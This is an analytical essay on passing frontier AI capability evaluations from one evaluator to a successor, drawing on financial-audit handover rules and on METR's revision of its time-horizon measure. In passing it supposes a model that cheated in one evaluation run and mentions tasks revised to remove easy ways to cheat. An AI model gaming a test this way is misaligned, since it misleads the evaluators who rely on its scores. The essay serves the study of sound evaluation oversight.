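Developers have reasonable objections to sharing these records, the most serious being that every additional reader could leak something. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or examine its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker. Token probabilities can also reveal details of a model's design. A successor could easily be a firm that works for several developers, and such a firm may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

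Charnock and colleagues propose controls used in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These measures reduce the risk but cannot make readers forget what they have read. That is a good reason to keep the sealed layer small and let few people into it, but not to withhold the working record from a successor. Because staff remember what they read, a firm that tests competing models should also assign different staff to each.

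Company lawyers may also object that a stored record can become evidence in court. A note that one team member put the chance of danger at 35% would look bad after an accident. Confidentiality rules only partly address this risk. SB 1047 would have exempted audit reports from California's public records law, and the amended RAISE Act similarly protects incident reports, but neither exemption would necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to produce its files.

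A good record can also help the company that kept it. Under SB 1047, the quality of a developer's documentation would have been relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, and a developer with no records would have struggled to show that it tested carefully. The greater danger is that staff will stop writing down their doubts. A retention schedule fixed in advance helps prevent this, because the company can delete old files on a known date without seeming to hide anything, as long as no investigation or lawsuit requires it to keep them.

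Cost is the weakest objection to keeping the files. Each run of Model A could use at most 20 million tokens. At about four characters per token, that is no more than 80 megabytes of text, or 80 gigabytes for a thousand runs. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a thousand transcripts of that size for ten years costs about $190.

Staff time costs much more, because somebody has to mask the dangerous commands, check requests and supervise the reading room. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could strain a developer's staff, and suggest common standards and a single contact person to save time on negotiation. They add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak, because a company that accepts a week of limited testing may still find a month of deep access too expensive.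 A stronger argument is that sorting files into layers during the evaluation takes far less work than doing it years later, when nobody remembers which commands were dangerous.

### Preserving retired models

A successor cannot re-run the test of Model A if the model no longer exists, even with a perfect record and full permission to read it. Charnock and colleagues say that continued access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it, is important for independent replication. The EU safety chapter, SB 1047 and both versions of RAISE cover keeping documents, but none requires a developer to preserve the model.

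The EU chapter even treats deleting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, as a normal outcome. Developers must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The chapter also gives some outside evaluators free access after release, but only to versions on the market and their counterparts with fewer safeguards. A developer can therefore end that access by retiring the model.

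Storing the weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $4,800 to store for ten years at the same price as the transcripts. Keeping the model available for use costs far more, because it occupies chips that could serve paying customers and engineers have to maintain old software. Stored weights are also still worth stealing, so the developer has to keep protecting them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights offline and restart the model for a few weeks when a successor has good reason to re-run a test.

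Developers can promise to preserve models before any law requires it. A promise to keep "all released models" would be too narrow, because it would not cover the tested version of Model A, which was never released and refused fewer requests than the public version. The promise should cover every version that a published safety claim relies on, along with its system prompt, safety filters and serving software. It should also state how long the developer will keep them, who can ask the developer to run them again, and what happens to them if the company is sold or closes.

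The evaluator can store a set of harmless test prompts with the model's original answers and token probabilities. After a restart, the successor can rerun the prompts and compare the results to check that the developer has restored the right version. Small differences are normal on new hardware, but large ones suggest a different model or different settings. For open models, evaluators can keep their own copy of the weights, with its fingerprint, instead of relying on the developer.

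If a developer will not preserve a model, it should at least give evaluators several weeks' notice before deleting it, so that they can run any tests the record still lacks. The extra runs that would have made Model A's result much firmer cost little while the model is available, but are impossible once it is deleted.

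## Handing over from one evaluator to the next

A well-kept record is of little use to a successor who can't get permission to read it, or who has a question only the first team can answer. Financial auditors have a rule for this, the PCAOB's *AS 2610* on changes of auditor, which derives from a standard the American Institute of CPAs issued in 1997.

### The American procedure

Suppose a furniture maker wants to replace its audit firm. Other firms can bid for the work without speaking to the current auditor, but a firm should not give its final acceptance until it has questioned that auditor and considered the answers. The current auditor only has to talk to the bidder the company selects.

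The successor has to initiate contact with the predecessor. It first asks the company for permission, because an auditor generally cannot disclose a client's confidential information without the client's consent. If the company refuses, or limits what the predecessor may say, the successor should ask why and consider whether to take the job.

With permission, the successor should ask about

- anything that bears on the integrity of the company's managers;
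- disagreements with them over accounting or auditing;
- what the predecessor told the board's audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and internal controls;
- why the predecessor thinks the company is changing auditor;
- unusual transactions, and dealings with related parties, such as a supplier that a director's family owns.

The predecessor should answer promptly and fully from the facts it knows. In unusual circumstances, such as a threatened lawsuit, it can limit its answer, but it should clearly say so. Otherwise, the successor can't tell whether silence about disagreements means that there were none or that a lawyer advised against mentioning them. Both firms must keep what they learn confidential, even if the successor turns the job down.

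The successor can also ask to review the predecessor's working papers, before or after accepting. The company again has to agree. The predecessor then usually makes itself available and shows papers on planning, internal controls, results and matters that will affect later years, such as an unsettled lawsuit. The predecessor decides which papers the successor may read and which it may copy.

If the successor later finds signs that the old accounts were wrong, under paragraph .21 it should ask the company to tell the predecessor and arrange a discussion among all three. It should also give the predecessor any information that might affect the old audit report. If the company refuses, or the discussion does not settle the matter, under paragraph .22 the successor should consider what this means for the current audit and whether to resign. It may also want to consult a lawyer.

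### The two model letters

AS 2610 includes two optional sample letters. In the first, the company confirms to the predecessor that it consents to the review and to full answers to the successor's questions, and that the review is meant to help the successor plan the next audit.

The second sets terms between the two firms. The predecessor doesn't promise that its papers will meet the successor's needs. It will copy papers that contain factual information about the company. The successor needs the predecessor's permission before voluntarily showing the material to anyone else, and must tell the predecessor about any court order to produce it.

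In the letter, the predecessor also states that it did not prepare its papers with the successor's review in mind. This is somewhat at odds with the board's rule on working papers, which the board wrote expecting successors to be among the papers' readers.

A successor that wants to see more can make three further promises. The first is not to comment to anyone on whether the old audit met professional standards. The second is not to testify as an expert on the audit's quality, or take other work that involves commenting on it. The third is not to use the old papers as evidence for its own opinion, except as the standard allows.

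### What the successor may rely on

The predecessor's papers can help the successor plan and contribute evidence about opening balances, the amounts carried forward from the year before. Gibson and McEachern (1998), in *The Once and Future Auditors*, explained that this evidence is the successor's own conclusions about the old work, and that the papers alone are never enough. Gibson worked for the American Institute of CPAs, and McEachern chaired its task force on the subject. For example, the successor might read how the predecessor tested the furniture maker's unpaid invoices, judge the test sound, and check fewer of those invoices itself. The opinion remains entirely the successor's, and the successor's report should not cite the predecessor's work as part of the basis for it.

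The rule is stricter for a reaudit, in which a new firm audits a year that the old firm has signed off. The old firm's papers and answers can help the new firm plan its audit, but they cannot support an opinion by themselves.

The international standard, ISA 510, allows more reliance on the predecessor's papers for opening balances. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510* (2026), requires the new auditor to do at least one of three things: review those papers, check whether this year's work gives evidence about the opening balances, or test the balances directly. A review may therefore be enough, depending on the predecessor's competence and independence. If the evidence remains inadequate, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

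AI evaluators can sometimes rely on a record more than either standard would suggest, because the record can contain the evidence itself. An audit file may state that somebody counted 600 chairs, but a successor cannot recount them from the file. The transcripts contain Model A's runs, so a successor can re-score all ten and take responsibility for the result. The transcripts cannot show whether the week of elicitation was done well or whether the team left out an eleventh run, so on those points the successor depends on the predecessor's skill and honesty.

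| Part of Model A's record | How far a successor should rely on it |
|---|---|
| Configuration and transcripts | As evidence, after checking the file fingerprints and comparing the runs with the developer's server logs |
| Scores | Only after re-scoring the transcripts |
| Elicitation | As evidence of what the team tried, not that nothing better was possible |
| The 15-point margin and the argument about defenders | As a starting point; the successor makes these judgments again |
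| The developer's confidential answers | Only after the developer confirms that they are still true |

### Stock that nobody can count again

Auditors usually attend a company's stock count, but a firm doing a reaudit cannot attend last year's count. Under paragraph .20 of AS 2610, the successor studies the old papers and questions the predecessor to decide what to test. If the stock is significant, the successor also observes or makes some counts at a later date and tests the transactions in between. If the furniture maker has 500 chairs today, and has sold 300 and bought 200 since the year-end, it must have had 500 + 300 − 200 = 600 chairs then.

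A withdrawn model presents a similar problem. The successor can run the old test on the nearest surviving version, much as an auditor can make a later stock count. The auditor can then work back to the earlier figure by adjusting for sales and purchases, but the successor cannot subtract three months of further training from today's success rate to recover Model A's 25%. The old transcripts therefore matter more to a successor evaluator than old count sheets do to an auditor.

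When auditors cannot fill such a gap, their report has to reflect it. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 510* (2009), since replaced by a later edition, includes a sample report by an auditor who was appointed halfway through the year and so missed the opening stock count. The auditor approves the closing balance sheet but qualifies the opinion on the year's profit, because profit also depends on the opening stock. A successor evaluator could likewise vouch for Model B's score but state that it cannot vouch for the improvement over Model A, which it was unable to re-run.

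### Why predecessors hold back

AS 2610 lets the predecessor decide how much to show the successor, even in a reaudit, where the successor may be looking for the predecessor's mistakes. Gibson and McEachern give three common reasons for refusing access: a lawsuit over the audit, an unfinished audit and unpaid fees. A lawsuit is the best reason, since papers handed to another firm could help the other side. Unpaid fees are a poor reason, because refusing access puts pressure on the client by making the successor's work harder.

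Predecessors also have commercial reasons to be wary. Cho, Lennox and Li (2024), in *Re-doing the audit*, studied 5,299 changes of auditor between 2005 and 2022 and found a reaudit in 748 (14%). The new firm was more likely to reaudit when it could expect to win more clients from the old firm, and it did win more afterwards. But reaudits also predicted later corrections to accounts that the old firm had approved, so the new firms seem to have found real errors.

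The promise not to comment is meant to overcome this reluctance, and it works to some extent. Gibson and McEachern report that written agreements had given successors greater access. But the promise has a serious drawback, because it also covers comments to the client. A successor that learns from the papers that the predecessor's audit fell short of professional standards cannot tell the client. It can raise a suspected error in the accounts only if its own audit brings the error to light.

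That exception would rarely help an AI evaluator, who may have no way to find an error except by reading the old transcripts. If Model A had cheated in run 2 and the predecessor had missed it, a successor bound by such a promise would have to keep quiet about a mistake in a published safety claim. Evaluators should refuse to sign one. METR already criticises developers' reports in public, and evaluators can accept public criticism too. A right of reply would protect the predecessor well enough, because it would see the criticism two weeks before publication and could answer in the same document.

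Without the promise, some predecessors would show less, so access should not depend on their goodwill. The EU's 2014 audit regulation makes access a legal requirement. Under Article 18, headed "Hand-over file", the old firm must give the new one its past reports to the audit committee and certain information it sent to regulators, and must be able to prove to the authorities that it did so. IAASA says an outgoing auditor in Ireland must also provide all relevant information about the company, including information on the latest audit. Handovers are also more regular in the EU because listed companies, banks and insurers generally have to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can extend the limit to 20 or 24 years under certain conditions.

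In Australia, an outgoing auditor who agrees to give a successor access to their papers ordinarily exchanges letters with them first, according to the AUASB, the country's standard-setter. In India, conduct rules forbid outgoing auditors from sharing their papers. New auditors there have to reconstruct the previous year's closing position from the client's records and signed accounts, and they rarely price this work correctly, according to the BCAJ, an Indian accountancy journal. An AI evaluator who takes over without the old record would be worse off than these auditors, because the developer may have neither the transcripts nor the model.

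### Whether contact improves the first audit

Direct evidence that talking to the predecessor improves a first audit is hard to find, but there is more research on timing. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* found that companies that hired a new auditor before the end of the third quarter of the financial year had audits no worse than companies that kept their auditor, while those that hired later were more likely to publish accounts with errors. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* similarly associates very late changes with qualified opinions, restated accounts and unfavourable market returns.

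Neither result shows that contact with the predecessor was the cause. An early start gives the new auditor time to question the predecessor, but also to learn the business. A company that parts with its auditor mid-audit may already be in trouble, perhaps because the two disagree about the accounts.

The findings still support appointing a successor evaluator early. Outside evaluators have sometimes had a week or less with a new model, and an evaluator who has a week and spends three days looking for a missing password loses almost half of it. The handover doesn't require access to the new model, so it can take place while the developer is still training it.

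### A handover procedure for AI evaluation

AI evaluators have some shared guidance but little on handovers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, has a guide for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network asks evaluators who refine a test to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results, which would help any successor. But the guide has no section on passing work to another team, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. OpenAI's guide covers what an evaluator should report but doesn't mention a change of evaluator. AISI's list of open questions includes what information evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be.

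The steps of AS 2610, with some changes, can fill the gap. Suppose that in February 2027 the developer of Model A hires a new firm to test Model B. The handover could go as follows.

1. The developer gives both firms written permission to talk. If it refuses or sets limits, the new firm asks why and records the answer.
2. Before accepting the job, the new firm sends the predecessor a list of questions. The predecessor replies in writing within ten working days and marks any answer that it has limited.
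3. The new firm decides whether to accept, and tells the developer what access it needs.
4. The predecessor hands over the index and the working record, and arranges supervised reading of the sealed files. The new firm checks the fingerprints, opens every file and runs the known solution while the people who built the test are still available to help.
5. The two teams meet, for part of the time without the developer, and go through the dropped runs and the main judgments. A written note of the meeting goes into both firms' records.
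6. The new firm writes down what it has accepted unchecked, what it has checked and what it has done again.
7. If the new firm finds a possible error in the old assessment, all three parties meet within two weeks.

The questions in the second step can follow the auditors' list, with some additions.

| Question for the predecessor | Nearest question in an audit | Possible answer about Model A |
|---|---|---|
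| Why did your work for the developer end? | Reasons for the change | "It wanted the next results in one week, and we asked for three." |
| Did you disagree about the tests, the scoring or the conclusion? | Disagreements with managers | "It wanted run 4 counted as a failure." |
| Did the developer tell you anything that proved wrong? | Managers' integrity | "It told us this version would not refuse. Runs 5 and 9 may be refusals." |
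| What concerns did you raise in private, and with whom? | Reports to the audit committee | "We told the safety team that one of us put the chance of crossing the threshold at 35%." |
| What other business do you have with the developer? | Dealings with related parties | "We also sell it monitoring software." |
| What did you ask for and not get? | None | "The type of hardware, and time for 64 more runs." |
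| Which result do you trust least? | None | "The 25% itself, since it comes from eight runs." |
| What do you know that is not in the record? | None | "The engineer who built the third machine has left. Here is her number." |
| Have you found any mistakes since you reported? | Possible errors in old accounts | "No, but we have not looked since October." |

The first question helps guard against evaluator shopping, in which a developer drops a strict evaluator for a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Until those exist, a successor can compare the predecessor's explanation of why the engagement ended with the developer's. If the developer cites cost but the predecessor describes an argument over run 4, the successor can start by examining run 4.

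The last step needs stronger enforcement than AS 2610 provides. Suppose the new firm discovers that the first machine was faulty in runs 5 and 9, so Model A was right to report that the network had no way in. Only six valid runs remain, and the success rate rises from 25% to 33%. Adding the 15-point margin gives 48%, just under the 50% limit. A developer that has already released Model A has good reason to delay the meeting. An auditor whose client delays can resign and consult a lawyer. An evaluator should also have the right to take an unresolved error to the developer's board committee after 30 days, and to any regulator responsible for the model.

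### Terms to settle in the first contract

Firms cooperate less readily after a contract has ended badly, so the developer and its first evaluator should agree on the handover when they start work. At that point neither knows who the successor will be, which makes fair terms easier to accept. The contract could include these terms:

- The developer consents in advance to a handover to any later evaluator appointed by the company, its board or a regulator, if the newcomer accepts the same duty of confidence.
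- The evaluator will answer a successor's questions for two years after its report. The developer pays for this time at the start, so that an unpaid bill cannot become a reason for silence.
- The evaluator hands over the whole working record by default. It lists anything it withholds and gives the reason.
- A successor may criticise the work in public after allowing time for a reply, but may not use the record to compete for the predecessor's other clients.
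- The successor may use the predecessor's private tasks and harness only to check or continue this assessment, and may not show them to the developer.
- The evaluator may pass on the developer's technical guidance. OpenAI, for example, gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models, and a successor needs the version that the predecessor followed.
- Both firms sign a list of what changed hands, and the developer's board committee keeps a copy. This borrows the EU's requirement that the old auditor be able to prove the handover took place.

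The term on private tasks protects the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and developers have information to protect, and that current arrangements protect evaluators' information particularly badly. An evaluator would be right to keep its private tasks out of any handover if nothing protected them from leaking into the developer's training data.

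### Where the comparison with auditing fails

A company also controls its auditor's access, but it has less power over the outcome than an AI developer does. American public companies must have their accounts audited, so a company that stops its old auditor from talking still has to find a new firm willing to proceed. The White House pledges are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a successor's questions could go without a successor. An auditor who is refused the old papers can also examine the current year's transactions and test the opening balances directly, as Gibson and McEachern point out, or write to banks and customers. An evaluator has few outside sources, because the developer usually holds the model and the server logs as well as the right to consent.

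Auditing rules also assume that one firm follows another. AS 2610 allows for at most two predecessors, the firm that last reported and a firm that began a later audit but did not finish it. But several evaluators often test the same AI model at once. METR, Apollo Research and AISI have all tested OpenAI's models, for example, and they may have had different versions, safeguards and access. A successor should therefore look for the evaluator that made each claim. A firm that takes over the network-intrusion tests needs to talk to the team that ran them, and may learn little from the team that tested for deception. Evaluators who are still testing could also ask each other questions, as when METR asked Apollo about an early version of Claude Opus 4. Developers could make this routine by giving all their evaluators permission to talk to one another.

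Government evaluators may be unable to answer a successor's questions. ISA 510 warns that secrecy laws can limit what a public-sector auditor may show a private successor. A firm taking over AISI's work could face the same limits even if the developer had agreed to disclosure, and should ask about them before accepting.

The greatest difference from auditing is that nobody licenses AI evaluators or can punish one who ignores a successor's letter. US auditors of public companies must register with the PCAOB, which can suspend or revoke the registration. Successor auditors also learn from these decisions. Cho and colleagues found that reaudits were more likely when the old firm had registration problems or had been barred from public company audits. Without such decisions to consult, a successor AI evaluator has to judge its predecessor's competence itself.

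The nearest thing to a licensing standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which specifies who may audit and certify a company's procedures for managing AI, known as its AI management system. Certifying these procedures is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the standard covers auditors' impartiality but not the evidence they use. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. Most had no independent external auditor, and more than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role.

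Several proposals could change this. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an oversight body that could revoke accreditation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' reported plans for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A body run by developers might be reluctant to help evaluators share information about them, so an independent body would be better placed to set a handover rule. The rule could simply require an accredited evaluator to answer a successor's reasonable questions or state that it is withholding something.

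## Re-running tests and continuing a series of measurements

The firm that takes over from Model A's evaluator in February 2027 has to test Model B, but its new harness could account for part of any change in the score. Before testing Model B, the firm should reproduce a few old results with the old materials to find out whether its copy of the test behaves like the predecessor's. It should then run the old and new set-ups side by side on the same model. After that, it can decide whether to continue the old series of scores, join it to a new one or start again.

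These side-by-side runs, or overlap runs, take more attempts than one might expect. If the new harness raised a model's true success rate from 25% to 40%, the firm would need about 150 runs in each harness for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At $10 per run, the 300 runs would cost $3,000, which is affordable, but the developer would also have to keep the model available long enough to finish them.

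METR made a change of this kind in January 2026, when it revised its main set of tasks and moved to different software for running them. METR was in effect its own successor, with access to every private task, the old code and its own staff, so an outside firm would probably find such a change harder.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the human working time at which the S-shaped curve of its success rate crosses 50%. METR assumes that a model completes a task with probability

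p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one. METR chooses h and β for each model so that the curve fits its passes and failures as closely as possible. Some tasks are variations on a theme, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

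*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizons for 80% success were roughly one-fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

To continue a series of measurements, a successor has to keep the definition of the measure as well as the data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used METR's data on human experts to calculate a different time horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the humans METR tested. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

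### New tasks and new software

METR named the revised version Time Horizon 1.1. According to METR, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, by rewriting the task, revising the human time or both. The other 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new set, carried over unchanged. Most of the removals and changes addressed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

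The old set also had too few hard tasks for the best models. METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its estimates for strong models more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

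At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023, with the AI Security Institute's Inspect. This should help any successor, because many other evaluators already use Inspect.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness, and some models had been too far behind the leaders of their time to affect the trend. METR ran two models, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI retired them. Other evaluators should also run new tasks on a model when they hear that it is about to be retired, even if the rest of the new set-up isn't ready.

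### Separating the tasks from the software

METR tested three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the move to Inspect lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised it by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect, so they had a larger effect than the change of software. For GPT-4o the two changes had effects of similar size, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither had much effect. If METR had compared only the first and last columns, it would have seen a 27% rise for o3 without being able to explain it.

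METR also ran two newer models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. METR then compared each of the five models' scores task by task using paired tests, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. If the software made no difference, five such tests would give two or more false alarms only about 2% of the time, so METR had good reason to think these two models were sensitive to the harness or its prompts.

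METR reported no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model's time horizon had risen by a third. A time horizon can depend on a few long tasks, so it is a poor way to check whether two set-ups are equivalent. Scores on individual tasks are better.

A second set of paired tests checked whether the move had broken any tasks. Only three of the 170 tasks differed significantly between the two systems, no more than chance would produce. With just five models per task, however, these tests could have detected only large faults.

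METR has since measured time horizons with two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, as the harness, and found no significant difference from its own harness. That result and the table are both evidence against using a fixed allowance for a change of harness. If the firm testing Model B found that its new harness added 15 percentage points to Model B's score, it could not assume that Model A would have gained the same amount. When METR changed its harness, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by a third, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was almost unchanged.

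### Whether the old and new series can be joined

The simplest way to join two series is to multiply the old values by a conversion factor. That works only if the change affected every model in about the same proportion. METR's announcement lists old and new estimates, in minutes, for seven models:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
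| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor fits these changes, because the weakest models' estimated time horizons fell and the stronger models' rose. This makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as progress being 20% more rapid, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means a growth rate 26% higher (165.3 ÷ 130.8 = 1.26). Over a year, time horizons would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

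METR fitted the new trend to fewer models than the old one, which could have caused some of the difference. A successor can check this by fitting both trends to the same models. For the seven models in the table, a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the estimates gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new. The new doubling time is also 21% shorter here, so the choice of models explains little of the difference.

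METR's explanation is that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. A written rule that fixed, for example, the share of cybersecurity tasks at each length would have let METR add long tasks without changing the balance between subjects.

The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old estimate and 107 to 161 for the new, but this does not mean the change is due to chance. METR points out that the intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while its two sets share many tasks.

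METR had no new estimates for the period before 2023, so it kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new series. The joined trend since 2019 doubles every 196 days, the same as before the revision. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that the revision had changed nothing. METR avoided this by reporting the recent trend separately, marking the old values on its graph and publishing both sets of data.

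METR's experience suggests when a successor can continue a series, when it can join the old series to a new one, and when it has to start again. The successor can continue on the same scale if overlap runs show no meaningful difference in scores, as when METR moved the new tasks from Vivaria to Inspect. If the scores do differ, the successor can join the two series and mark the break, provided that several models, from weak to strong, have scores in both. If no model has scores in both, or the old test can no longer measure the models that matter, the successor has to start a new series.

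METR may soon have to start again itself. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of it. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are hard to make. METR developed one set with Epoch AI, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

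An evaluator should therefore build the harder test while models still fail part of the old one. If Model B captures the flag in every run on the three-machine network, the evaluator can measure how it does on a ten-machine network but will learn little about how the two networks compare. To compare them, the evaluator needs to run both tests on models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on each.

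### What an outsider could have repeated

Outsiders have already used METR's published results to refit its curves and recalculate the trend. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, refitted the curves for 18 models and found a doubling time of 121 days with METR's type of curve and 130 days with a more flexible one, which assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. Both are close to METR's figure of 131 days.

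Estimates for single models were much less stable than the trend. The flexible curve put GPT-5's time horizon at 108 minutes, about half of METR's estimate of 214 minutes and below METR's confidence interval. An outsider can therefore confirm the trend with more confidence than any one model's score, but a decision to release a model usually depends on that model's score.

The stored data also allowed work that METR had not done. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, used the results of individual runs in METR's files to model the errors in the human times, which would not have been possible with only an average time for each task. Korenblit also tested whether progress had sped up at some point and found a bend in early 2024, though a straight line fitted almost as well.

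Re-running the tests would have been much harder, because METR keeps 194 of the 228 tasks private. The 34 public tasks are a poor substitute, because they include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but only 28 of the 157 from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, and one of the 66 very short tasks. Even the RE-Bench group had changed from the old set, which contained seven of these tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

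A model's results on public and private tasks can differ greatly. When METR left out the public tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of problem. Either way, an outsider who ran only the public tasks would probably have overestimated the model.

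An outside successor could therefore have checked METR's arithmetic in January 2026 and compared Vivaria with Inspect on the public tasks, since both tools are publicly available. It could not have repeated the full overlap runs without the private tasks, or tested the withdrawn models at all.

### The mistake in the January estimates

METR corrected a mistake in the January estimates on 3 March 2026. Its curve-fitting program had subtracted a penalty of β² from the score for how well each curve matched the data. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to prevent extreme results from small amounts of data, but this one made every curve a little too shallow.

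A shallow curve can exaggerate a strong model's time horizon. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to show where its success rate falls. With β = 1, the formula puts its time horizon at 9 hours. With β = 0.8, it gives 9^(1/0.8), or 15.6 hours. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, that the penalty had little effect where there was plenty of data but began to matter as models approached the limit of the task set. Barnes concluded that people should always look at their data on a graph.

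The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. METR needed no new runs because it had kept the result of every attempt, the human time and weight for each task, and the code that contained the penalty. If METR had kept only the published time horizons, it could not have corrected the estimates for models that developers had since withdrawn.

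METR's change log gives the date of the correction, and a note published on 20 March explains the mistake. Neither names the person who found it. METR's *Notes* credit the explanation to Alexander Barry, a statistician who says he does "some work with METR". The finder's name matters less than the date and the reason, but a successor might want to ask that person how they found the mistake and what else they checked.

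A successor also needs to know which version of the code produced each number. The January estimates, including the 214 minutes for GPT-5, predate the correction, so the current code will not reproduce them exactly. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and revised it 11 days later. Two reports could therefore give different time horizons for the same model even if it was tested only once.

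Barry also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results, mostly using Opus 4.6, then the strongest model METR had measured. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The original curve was shallow partly because of a few failures on easy tasks, so removing them made it steeper. METR (2026) describes a related weakness. The curve cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can receive a lower 80% time horizon.

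Other changes also tended to lower the result for Opus 4.6:

- Treating every task as at most eight hours long reduced recent models' time horizons by 10% to 15%.
- Allowing for errors in the human times reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%, though Barry regards this figure as very uncertain.
- Using different curves reduced it by up to 35%. A version with the same steepness for every model was best at predicting results that Barry had held back.

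Nearly all of these results stay within METR's confidence intervals, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of them. A successor might reasonably prefer the version with a common steepness. It should then recalculate the values for every model in the series, which is easy with the stored results, and publish the old and new values together. Changing the method only for new models would create a break in the series that readers could mistake for a change in the pace of progress.

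### When several organisations test the same model

Two published scores that agree may come from one test. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its estimates from METR, so it adds no new evidence. An independent check requires new runs, and the Evaluation Cards project found that their results often differ from the original.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, and noted that the two tests used different versions of the problem set, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in its own. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December.

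The different problems cannot explain the whole gap. If the larger set contained the smaller one, and o3 had solved 25% of the 180 problems and none of the other 110, it would still have scored about 16% on the full set. Epoch AI would have needed OpenAI's harness and budget, and the December model, to separate the remaining causes.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They did this partly to learn how small differences in method affect the results of the same test. Because the model is open, every institute could use identical weights, so any difference between their results had to come from the prompts, the software, the scoring or chance.

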